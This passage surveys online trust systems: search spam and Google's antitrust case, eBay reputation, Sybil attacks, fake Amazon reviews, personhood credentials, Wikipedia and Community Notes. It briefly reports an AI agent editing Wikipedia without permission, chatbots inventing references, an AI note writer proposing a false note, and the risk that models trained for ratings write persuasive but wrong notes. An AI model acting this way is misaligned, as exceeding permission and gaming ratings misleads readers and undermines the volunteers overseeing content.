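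In March 2024 Google announced rules against three practices. One was producing pages in bulk to manipulate rankings. Another was buying expired web addresses for their old reputation, which Bevendorff and colleagues had seen on some of the spam sites they studied. The third was what the trade calls parasite SEO, where an outside company pays an established site, often a newspaper, to host pages that would rank poorly anywhere else. A coupon page on a newspaper's site, for example, benefits from links to the newspaper's journalism.

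The last rule hurt publishers who depended on the income, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was treating them unfairly. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* calls the investigation misguided and points out that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim. Google is probably right that many of these pages mislead readers, who see the newspaper's name and assume its journalists stand behind the pages. The publishers also have a point, since Google writes the rule, decides who has broken it and competes with publishers for advertising.

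It is hard to say whether the new rules improved the results. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) notes that researchers still have no robust and affordable way to track search quality over time. Search companies test their own results, which raises doubts about neutrality, and academic comparisons have typically used fewer than 100 queries. Cranfield's method needs people to judge every result, and on the web those judgements go out of date as pages and spammers' tactics change.

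Grossman's *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) used a much larger set of 11,500 queries, but compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI-written answers instead of with its earlier results. The ordinary results were significantly more likely than the AI-written answers to draw on popular websites and on government and educational ones. This suggests ordinary search still favours established institutions, as TrustRank did by design, though well-known sites can be wrong. Some spammers now target the AI-written answers. According to *GEOHunter* (2026), they no longer need to build their own sites and links, because an article on a platform that the answer engine already treats as reliable may be enough.

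### Advertising and search

Advertising funded most search engines, and Brin and Page wrote in an appendix that they expected such engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". When someone searched their prototype for "cellular phone", one of the top results was a study of how phones distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that took money from phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

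Brin and Page gave two examples from other engines. OpenText reportedly sold places at the top of its results, which caused an uproar, and it soon ceased to be a serious competitor. Another engine, which they did not name, failed to list a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement that appeared with that search, and would have needed it less if the engine had worked properly. Brin and Page worried most about small adjustments in favour of friendly companies, because outsiders could hardly detect them. They wanted at least one competitive search engine to be transparent and run by academics.

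They founded a company that same year, and it began selling advertisements in 2000. Google avoided OpenText's mistake by labelling these and keeping them separate from the ordinary results. It also avoided the crude form of the airline example. *The enshittification of online search?* describes an earlier test in which people looked for a particular website. Google found the right one in 95.3% of searches, and Bing did so in 76.6%. Companies still often buy advertisements for their own names, because a rival's advertisement might otherwise appear above their homepage.

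The best evidence about Google's incentives comes from the antitrust case that the US Justice Department brought in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and its accompanying text advertisements through exclusive agreements with companies that distribute its search engine (summarised in US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). For example, Google had paid phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine.

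The 2024 ruling also described an internal Google study from 2020, which found that the company would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. This is close to what Brin and Page had feared, though the study did not show that Google had actually lowered quality. Mehta also wrote that Google had the best search engine in the industry. Emails from the case show that Ben Gomes, then head of search, worried in 2019 that the search team was getting too involved with advertising. They show pressure from the advertising side but don't establish that anyone changed the ranking because of it.

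Advertisers fared worse than the 1998 appendix suggests. PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* quotes the court's findings that Google used "pricing knobs" to raise the price of text advertisements. Google made the increases in small steps so that advertisers would mistake them for normal auction fluctuations. Brin and Page had pictured a search engine that served its advertisers at its users' expense, but the court found that Google was powerful enough to overcharge its advertisers and had little to fear from its users if quality slipped.

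In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to end its exclusive agreements but allowed it to keep paying for distribution and to keep its Chrome browser (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*). The rise of AI products that might compete with search had become one of the biggest factors in the case. The judgment runs for six years (text reproduced in Picker, 2025, *Antitrust*). Google must also share some of its search data with competitors and disclose changes to its advertising auctions, which will make it easier for advertisers to see why their prices have gone up. The order does not require Google to publish how it ranks ordinary results, so the small adjustments that worried Brin and Page would still be very hard for outsiders to detect.

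## Online reputation systems and fake reviews, 1995–2026

A search engine can help a buyer find a shop, but a high ranking doesn't show whether the shop will send what it advertises. eBay, which opened in 1995 as an auction site, had this problem with nearly every sale. Buyers usually paid before sellers posted the goods. Buyer and seller were strangers who would probably never deal with each other again, so a seller who kept the money and sent nothing had little to lose.

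Honest sellers also suffer when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the old records for sale are in good condition and worth $20 to buyers, half are scratched and worth $4, and buyers can't tell which is which. They will pay about $12. Owners who value their good records at $15 won't sell at that price, so the good records leave the market, and buyers who notice this will pay only $4. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, with used cars as his example.

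A reputation system collects ratings of past conduct and shows them to people deciding whom or what to trust. In 1996 eBay began letting buyers and sellers rate each other +1, 0 or −1 with a line of comment, and it later showed each seller's total beside the seller's items. Such a system needs traders who keep the same identity long enough to have something to lose, buyers who leave ratings, and later buyers who act on them. But anyone can register again under a new name, and rating a seller takes time and mostly benefits other people.

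### The postcard experiment

Sellers with good ratings often get higher prices, but they may also write better descriptions or stock better goods. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) separated these explanations by having the same person sell under several names. John Swanson, a postcard dealer and co-author of the paper, had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and assembled 200 pairs of similar lots of old postcards. He offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other through one of the new accounts. The two lots had the same starting price and terms but went on sale in different weeks so that bidders would not notice the pairing.

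The established account sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%. Allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established account, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to 19% more. Some of the difference may have come from Swanson's regular customers. Counted lot by lot, people who had rated him before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on the established account's lots, but only 11% on the new accounts' lots. The experiment also covered only one dealer and one kind of cheap collectible.

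In a second trial, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left each account one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. Over 35 more pairs of lots, the complaints made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay. The trial was small, but buyers had good reason to care about a seller's past complaints. In eBay data from 1999, 0.71% of sales by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record led to a neutral or negative rating, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with one earlier blemish.

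Resnick and colleagues suspect that most eBay buyers never clicked through to the comments. eBay showed only the seller's positive ratings minus the negative ones beside each item, so a seller with 14 positive ratings and two negative ones looked the same as a seller with 12 positive ratings and no negative ones. In 2003 eBay added the percentage of positive ratings. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after that change.

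### Why almost everyone has a good rating

About half of eBay's buyers left ratings in the site's early years, but sellers received a negative one only 1% of the time. This was partly because sellers could rate buyers too, and buyers feared that a complaint might bring a negative rating in return. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention a buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than he had paid and a request not to leave a negative comment. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had to urge users to complain when they had good reason to. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

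In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis studied eBay's records from 2011 and found that the average seller had 99.3% positive ratings and the median seller 100%. They proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, including those that buyers didn't rate. For example, two sellers with 99 positive ratings and one negative would both show 99% on the usual measure. If one had made 120 sales and the other 150, the new measure would give them 82.5% and 66%. When eBay tried moving sellers with higher scores on this measure up its search results, buyers who saw those results were more likely to return to the site.

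Airbnb, where guests and hosts review each other, tried hiding each review until both sides had written one or the deadline had passed. Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz found in an experiment that this reduced retaliation but barely lowered average ratings. Politeness probably also helps keep ratings high, since many guests find it awkward to complain in public about someone whose home they stayed in.

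### The price of a fresh start

Bad ratings deter cheating only if cheats can't escape them. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who faked an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse and then to others. After a different impostor deceived a group for parents of premature babies, its members agreed to prove that they were such parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

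Friedman and Resnick model the problem as a game in which players meet in random pairs each round. If both behave well, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. When nobody can change names, players can sustain good behavior by punishing a known cheat in the next round. When players can change names freely, a player can cheat, collect the extra 1 and return as an apparent newcomer. To prevent this, the others have to treat newcomers badly enough that a player loses at least as much by starting again as they gain by cheating.

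Suppose a tenth of the players are replaced after each round. In a large group where mistakes are rare, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the times they meet, and newcomers have to accept it. Honest newcomers are cheated too, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have returned under new names. The group loses about 5% of what it would earn if everyone always behaved well. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better once a few players are malicious or make mistakes.

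Newcomers can face several disadvantages. Swanson's new accounts got lower prices. People who traded cards for the game Magic online expected a newcomer to send a card first and hope for one in return. A site can also require a long registration or charge a fee. A fee wastes less of everyone's time, but one high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest people who have little money.

Cheats can also create many false identities to gain undue influence in a system. This is called a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. The link farms that manipulated PageRank worked in much the same way, with pages instead of people. John Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked how a computer network could prevent this without a central authority to check identities. The only direct way to show that two strangers are different people is to have them do something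 that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. If the puzzles are easy enough for the honest user with the weakest computer, an attacker with a thousand times that computing power can pass as a thousand people. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass as any number of people.

Letting members vouch for each other doesn't keep out false identities. If five vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets five false identities in can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that large networks need some authority to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 later papers and found that about half either proposed such certification or offered no solution.

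Shopping sites can tie reviews to purchases, a partial defence that Douceur's network lacked. eBay accepted ratings only from people who had completed a sale. Amazon lets customers review products they didn't buy there, but labels a review "Verified Purchase" if the reviewer did. A seller who wants fake reviews with that label has to pay for the purchases.

### The market for fake Amazon reviews

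Amazon sellers who want fake reviews have to recruit customers to write them, whereas eighteenth-century booksellers could praise their own books in review journals they controlled. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) found sellers recruiting in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020 there were about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members each, though many people belonged to more than one.

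A seller would post a product photo and search words but no link, because Amazon might trace one. The recruit searched for the product, bought it at full price, waited about ten days and posted a five-star review, preferably long and with photos. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also made an additional payment, which averaged $6.24. Research assistants picked posts from these groups between October 2019 and June 2020, found the products on Amazon and built a sample of about 1,500.

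Fake reviews pay off sooner for products that are cheap to make. Suppose two products sell for $25, but one costs $15 to make and the other $20. Including Amazon's 8% commission, sales tax and PayPal's fee, one fake review costs the seller of the cheaper product about $19.40. That seller makes $8 on each genuine sale, so it takes two or three additional sales to recover the cost. The other seller spends about $24.40 on a review and makes $3 on each sale, so it takes eight or nine. Unlike education in Spence's example, fake reviews may well cost less for sellers of worse goods, which are often cheaper to make.

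Most of these products already had good ratings before the recruiting began. Their average was 4.4 stars, slightly above that of their competitors, although earlier fake reviews may have contributed. After recruiting began, new reviews per week roughly doubled, and the average new rating rose from about 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5 before the increase faded within two to four weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, and fell again after the recruiting stopped.

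Many sellers also cut prices or advertised more at the same time, so these figures alone don't show that the reviews raised sales. A better test came in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sherry He and colleagues identified 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers around then and so benefited little. They compared these with products whose sellers had recruited at other times, adjusting for other differences between the groups. Successful recruiting lowered a product's sales-rank number by nearly a third, and a lower number means more sales.

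Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of the products in the sample. It seems to have targeted the right ones, because the deleted reviews had higher ratings and nearly twice as many photos as those it kept. But it was slow. The median deleted review stayed up for 53 days and the average one for more than 100, while half of the campaigns to recruit reviewers lasted six days or less. The products also kept their higher positions in Amazon's search results for at least two months after recruiting stopped, so Amazon could have done more by demoting them.

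Sherry He and colleagues found that the share of one-star reviews for Amazon products rose after sellers stopped recruiting people to write fake reviews. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the recruiting began, the share passed 20% within two months of its end. These results contradict the argument of some economists that fake reviews might do little harm because the seller of a good new product can afford to pay for its first reviews, since satisfied customers will keep the ratings high afterwards. Some customers may give one star partly to drag down a rating they think is inflated, so the figure may exaggerate how bad the products were, but these customers evidently felt misled.

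### Reviews written by AI

Sellers in the Facebook groups needed recruits who could write convincing English, and AI models now write it for almost nothing. Weiyao Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked people to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and AI models did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and particularly bad at recognising fake negative ones.

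Software built to detect AI text may do better. In 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells such a detector, ran it on about 30,000 reviews of best-selling Amazon products and flagged about 3% as AI-written. More than 90% of the flagged reviews carried the "Verified Purchase" label. The 3% figure is an estimate, because the company had no independent record of who wrote the reviews. Some AI-written reviews may also be honest, since a customer who dislikes writing may ask a chatbot to turn notes into a paragraph. And a detector of AI text would miss fake reviews that recruited reviewers wrote themselves.

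AI probably makes less difference to fake reviews on Amazon than on sites that accept reviews from anyone. The seller of the $25 product spent about $19 per review on manufacturing, taxes and fees, even when the recruit wrote the text for free. On a map service that requires no proof of purchase, a fake review needs only an account and some text, so generating the text with AI removes much of the cost.

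### The US rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a specific rule against fake reviews since 21 October 2024. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the rule bars businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, and from offering rewards on condition that a review is positive or negative. Businesses also may not pass off a site they control as an independent reviewer, use threats to suppress bad reviews, or buy fake followers. The rule also bars company insiders from hiding their connection.

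Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If a court treated 100 fake reviews as 100 violations, the seller of the $25 product would risk $5.3 million for reviews that cost less than $2,000. Even a small chance of getting caught should therefore deter a seller within the FTC's reach, but many sellers are outside it. Sherry He and colleagues matched about 70% of the products they studied to US trademark records, and 84% of those had sellers in China. A platform does not break the rule merely by hosting reviews that others have faked, so Amazon can decide how hard to look for them.

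The FTC took no public action under the rule for over a year, then sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) describes some of the conduct the agency flagged, such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller. It accused them of having employees post fake reviews and of rewarding customers for five-star reviews.

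In May the US Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company. According to the FTC, the company created thousands of listings for local repair firms that did not exist, and diluted real one-star reviews with fake five-star ones. A firm with ten one-star reviews can raise its average to 4.5 with only 70 fake five-star reviews.

The FTC has been less willing to act against companies that make the tools. In 2024 an FTC order banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering to generate reviews. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, deciding that the facts in its complaint did not show a violation and that the order unduly burdened innovation.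 Businesses that post fake reviews remain liable, but a single tool can serve thousands of them, and investigators have to find them one at a time.

### Proving that someone is a person

Sites could stop cheats from starting again if they knew every user's real name, but this would drive away people with good reason for privacy, such as members of a support group for people with AIDS. Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise in which an issuer checks who someone is and gives that person one identifier for each community, without learning which identifier it is. A credential that shows its holder is one real person, without naming them, is now called a personhood credential or proof of personhood.

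Friedman and Resnick compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant puts a slip with a new pseudonym inside, seals the envelope and signs the outside with her real name. The issuer checks that she has not applied before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon copies the issuer's signature onto the slip. When she takes out the slip and uses it, anyone can see that the issuer signed it, even though the issuer never saw the pseudonym.

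Arithmetic can do the same. In a toy version, the issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, dividing by 33 and seeing whether the remainder is the original number.

1. The applicant's pseudonym is the number 5. She secretly chooses 2 as a mask and multiplies 5 by 2³, which gives 40. Dividing by 33 leaves 7, and she sends the 7 to the issuer.
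2. The issuer checks her identity and signs the 7. The 7th power of 7 is 823,543, which leaves 28 when divided by 33.
3. She divides 28 by her mask, 2, and gets 14, which is the issuer's signature on 5.
4. A website cubes 14 to get 2,744. Dividing by 33 leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and cannot connect them with 5 and 14 without knowing the mask. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so nobody can work out the issuer's secret power. If a pseudonym appears moments after the issuer signs an envelope, the issuer might still guess who is behind it, so holders should wait a while before using their pseudonyms.

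World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is the largest attempt to limit people to one account per site. Its Orb device photographs a person's irises, and software checks that they have not been registered before. The person's phone can later prove to a website that it holds a registered credential without revealing which one. It also sends a number that stays the same for that person on that site but differs on every other site. This lets the site refuse a second account while preventing sites from tracking someone by comparing their records. World had registered more than 12 million people by the middle of 2025, still a tiny share of internet users. The European Union has required its member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These must allow pseudonyms, but that alone doesn't limit people to one account per site.

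One objection is that such credentials exclude people who have no identity papers, live far from an Orb or refuse to have their eyes scanned. *Personhood credentials* (2024), in which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues argue for the idea, recommends having several issuers with different methods. This helps, but someone who qualifies with five issuers can get five credentials, so sites that accept all of them give up the strict limit of one per person.

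Having several issuers also reduces the power of each. A sole issuer could shut a critic out of much of the internet. Blind signatures keep an issuer from tracing people, but a dishonest one could still secretly sign a million pseudonyms for itself. Outside audits can make this harder. Governments have worried more about how World collects its data. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data. In January 2025, Brazil's authority barred it from paying people for iris scans, because poor people might not feel free to refuse the money.

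Holders can also sell or rent out their credentials, and thieves can steal them. In 2023, people in China were reportedly buying World accounts that others had verified, for about $30 each. World responded with a check that compares the phone user's face with a picture from the original scan. This stops most thieves and buyers, but not an owner who does the check on a customer's behalf. Even so, renting every account from a different person costs an attacker much more than creating accounts with a program.

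A personhood credential also does not show who or what wrote a text, so its holder can post machine-written text. The recruits in the Facebook groups were real people with Amazon accounts, review histories and genuine purchases. Each would have qualified for a credential, and today each could have a chatbot write the reviews.

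## Volunteer checking on Wikipedia and Community Notes, 2001–2026

Wikipedia has never asked its writers to identify themselves, whereas review sites try to verify that reviewers are real customers. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started Wikipedia in January 2001 as a side project of Nupedia, an encyclopedia that put each expert's article through seven stages of review. Nupedia completed only about two dozen articles before it closed. Wikipedia let anyone publish at once and relied on other volunteers to check the articles afterwards.

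### How Wikipedia checks itself

Wikipedia's central rule is that readers must be able to check a claim against a published source. *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026), by Notabilias, a firm that advises people on Wikipedia articles, points out that the rule requires only that a source support the claim, not that the claim be true. This lets volunteers check articles on subjects they know little about. Two editors who disagree about a fungus can both check the cited handbook, even if they never settle which of them knows more. The drawback is that Wikipedia repeats any mistake its sources share.

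Wikipedia keeps every saved version of every page. Anyone can compare two versions, see which account made the change and restore the older text in a few seconds. Once somebody notices vandalism, undoing it therefore takes no more effort than committing it.

Wikipedia volunteers look for bad edits in a running list of recent changes, and many keep a watchlist of pages they care about. Bots handle the obvious cases. ClueBot NG, which began running in 2010, was trained on edits that volunteers had sorted into vandalism and honest work. It scores each new edit and undoes those above a threshold. Its operators set the threshold so that it would wrongly undo about one good edit in a thousand, and estimated that it then caught about 40% of vandalism. They could accept missing the rest because people were checking the remaining edits, whereas a newcomer whose honest edit is undone may never come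 back.

Mistakes last longest on pages that nobody watches. In 2005 an anonymous editor wrote that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, and the claim stayed up for about four months. Later that year *Nature* had experts review 42 pairs of science articles. They found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in Encyclopaedia Britannica, which disputed the method. Science articles attract knowledgeable editors, so this result was weak evidence about the accuracy of obscure biographies.

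### Articles written by AI

A chatbot can write an article with twenty footnotes in a minute, but a volunteer may need an hour to check whether each source exists and supports the sentence it follows. Fluent prose and full references used to be signs of careful work because they took effort to produce. On Wikipedia, they are now often signs of careless work.

Volunteers formed WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find AI-written articles and repair or delete them. In 2024, Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff ran two AI detectors on English Wikipedia articles created that August. The detectors, set to flag only 1% of articles written before ChatGPT appeared, flagged about 5% of the new ones.

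Deleting an article normally requires a week-long discussion. In August 2025 English Wikipedia began letting administrators immediately delete an AI-written page if it showed signs that nobody had reviewed it, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. The rule is deliberately narrow because many people also write in the bland style typical of chatbots.

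In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors voted 44 to 2 to ban the use of AI models to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still use them to correct their own prose and to help with translation. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). English Wikipedia also blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had been editing without permission. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP in June that newer models invent facts less often, but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Wales thought AI could still help by alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

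English Wikipedia's ban on AI-written text is hard to enforce, since people can remove the telltale signs before pasting it in. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes how volunteers' detection methods keep evolving. But the ban saves volunteers some work, because a patroller who is confident that a chatbot wrote a page can now remove it for that reason, without first disproving each claim.

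The sourcing rule has a weakness that banning AI text doesn't fix. The French technology publication Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. A human editor may have added such a reference in good faith, and the cited page may fully support the Wikipedia article. A volunteer who only compares the two will find nothing wrong, even if no reporter ever looked into the matter.

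AI also affects how many people visit Wikipedia. Wales said in June that human traffic had fallen by 8%, which he called significant but not catastrophic (InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026)). Wikipedia is funded by donations, so it loses no advertising income when people read its facts in a chatbot's answer or an AI-written encyclopedia, but it does lose chances to recruit editors, who usually start as readers. For now it has plenty of editors, with more than 250,000 people making at least one edit a month.

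### How Community Notes finds agreement

Wikipedia's editors have to agree on one text for each article, whereas Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, adds a note beneath a disputed post and leaves the post unchanged. X, then called Twitter, launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021. Contributors write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

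If a simple majority decided, the larger political camp could publish whatever notes it liked. X therefore uses a bridging algorithm, a ranking method that rewards agreement among people who usually disagree. It predicts every rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

- μ is how favourably people rate notes in general.
- The rater intercept is how generous this rater is.
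- The note intercept is how helpful the note is after allowing for everything else.
- The rater factor is the rater's viewpoint, as a positive or negative number.
- The note factor is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other.

The system looks for the set of numbers that best predicts the ratings people gave, using no information about their politics. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways therefore end up with factors of opposite sign. To be published, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks, as Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings*.

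Suppose μ is 0.3, all rater intercepts are zero, and two raters have factors of +1 and −1. Call the note's intercept i and its factor f. If both raters give the note a 1, then 0.3 + i + f = 1 and 0.3 + i − f = 1. The solution is i = 0.7 and f = 0, so the system shows the note. If the second rater gives it a 0 instead, the solution is i = 0.2 and f = 0.5, and the note stays hidden.

More votes from one side don't raise a note's intercept. If nine raters with a factor of +1 give the second note a 1 and one rater with a factor of −1 gives it a 0, the same two numbers still predict all ten ratings exactly. The note has 90% approval, but its intercept is still 0.2.

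If only people with a factor of +1 rate a note, and all give it a 1, any note intercept i and note factor f that add up to 0.7 will fit. The system chooses between them by penalizing large numbers, five times as heavily for intercepts as for factors. The penalty is lowest with an intercept of about 0.12 and a factor of about 0.58. The system thus attributes most of the praise to a shared viewpoint until someone with the opposing viewpoint rates the note.

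The penalty also means two raters are never enough in practice. Laprevotte calculates that it works like giving every note about nine imaginary ratings that show no helpfulness. With two real ratings, the intercept of 0.7 in the example would shrink to 0.13. The note would need 12 such ratings to reach 0.40.

### What a note does to a post

Notes seem to reduce reposting once people can see them. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed about 40,000 posts on which contributors had proposed notes. They compared each post that received a visible note with a combination of similar posts that had no visible note and had spread in the same way until the note appeared. After that, people reposted the post with the note about 46% less than the comparison predicted.

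Over the whole life of a post, however, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the reposting happened before the note appeared. Notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, and by then a post has usually had about 80% of its likes, replies and reposts, according to research that Laprevotte cites.

Medical professionals checked 205 published Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97% to be accurate. The subject has plenty of authoritative sources, so the figure may not hold for notes about a war or an election. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, by Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), points out that contributors often rely on professional fact-checkers, news media and Wikipedia. Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system in 2025, so it stopped paying for some of the work its volunteers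 need.

### Notes that nobody sees

X never shows most Community Notes to the public. The share it published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Of the 857,256 notes Laprevotte examined from November 2025 to August 2026, X published 91,670, or 10.7%. The earlier figures leave out notes arguing that a post needs no correction, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable. Meta publishes about 6% of the notes its users propose.

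Many of the unpublished notes should stay unpublished, but some are accurate. Truong and colleagues cite a study of misleading posts for which somebody had written an accurate note. X never showed the note on 74% of them. A note may fail because too few people rate it, or because the two camps disagree about it. Divisive falsehoods may need correcting most, but accurate notes on them are the least likely to win approval from both sides. When no note appears, a reader can't tell whether the post is accurate, unchecked or disputed.

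Later ratings can push a published note back below the threshold, so publication isn't final. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, and those on science and the economy were less likely.

Truong and colleagues tested the Community Notes algorithm on simulated raters, which let them compare its decisions with the true quality of each note. When every rater rated every note and opinion was not polarised, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse and uneven as they are on X, it missed more than 40%, even when all the raters were honest.

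They then added raters who deliberately marked good notes down. The algorithm ignores people who often disagree with the final verdicts, which worked while saboteurs were rare. Once about 12% of all raters were consistently marking good notes down, they changed the final verdicts, and the algorithm failed completely. Organised groups can also suppress notes unfavourable to their side by targeting only those notes. These results come from a model, and 12% of all raters on X would be a very large group. But most notes have few raters, so a small group could strongly affect a single note.

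A group can also try to publish bad notes by faking agreement between raters who usually disagree. This takes longer than an ordinary Sybil attack because the group needs accounts with a history of rating on opposite sides. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford University and X, studied coordinated rating in simulations. X changed its algorithm in response before the paper was published.

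Laprevotte proposes a way for X to publish more notes by requiring less evidence. A note would appear if its ratings were at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X had already published. Used alongside the present system, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, an increase of 39%. X sometimes asks contributors to rate notes chosen at random, which gives a less partisan sample of opinion. In that sample, 86% of ratings for the added notes were favourable, compared with 91% for the notes X published.

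The proposal would raise recall but slightly lower precision. In Laprevotte's tests, it cut the share of targeted notes that a single hostile account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the share that five accounts working together could push through from 4.0% to 17.7%.

### AI writers join in

Another remedy for missing and late notes is to have software write more of them. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), a group of X staff and academics, proposed that both people and AI models should write notes but only people should rate them. In their view, trust in a note comes from the people who approve it, so it matters less who drafted it. Software could cover far more posts than volunteers, including obscure claims that no volunteer checks.

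They also warned that a model trained to win good ratings might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. Too many notes could overwhelm the raters, and people might stop writing notes if software did it faster.

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a new writer must pass an entry test in which X checks its 50 most recent notes for working links, abuse and opinionated language. After that, the number of notes it may submit each day depends on how raters receive them. A writer whose helpful notes outnumber its rejected ones by 10% of its total may submit 50 a day, and one whose margin is 20% may submit 500.

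A false note can do harm even if raters never approve it. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017, when the video was new. X never published the note, but contributors can see drafts. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes how screenshots of the draft spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. The AI writer eventually posted a correction.

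### Whether AI notes are better

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker, who had both worked on the 2025 proposal, report running their own AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. The software searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether a post needed a note, and wrote one if so. It produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 contributors gave the two sets 108,169 ratings.

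X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But X only offered a post to AI writers after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51. The penalty in the algorithm holds back notes with few ratings, so a late note can go unpublished even if the people who see it like it.

Li and Bakker therefore looked at the individual ratings. Among politically neutral raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters, but close to zero among right-leaning ones. They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes again did better, with an average intercept of 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would have been published was too small to rule out chance.

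*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street, covered all 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, including 31,464 by AI accounts. X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones, the reverse of Li and Bakker's result. Among notes that received a final verdict, helpful or not, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated helpful.

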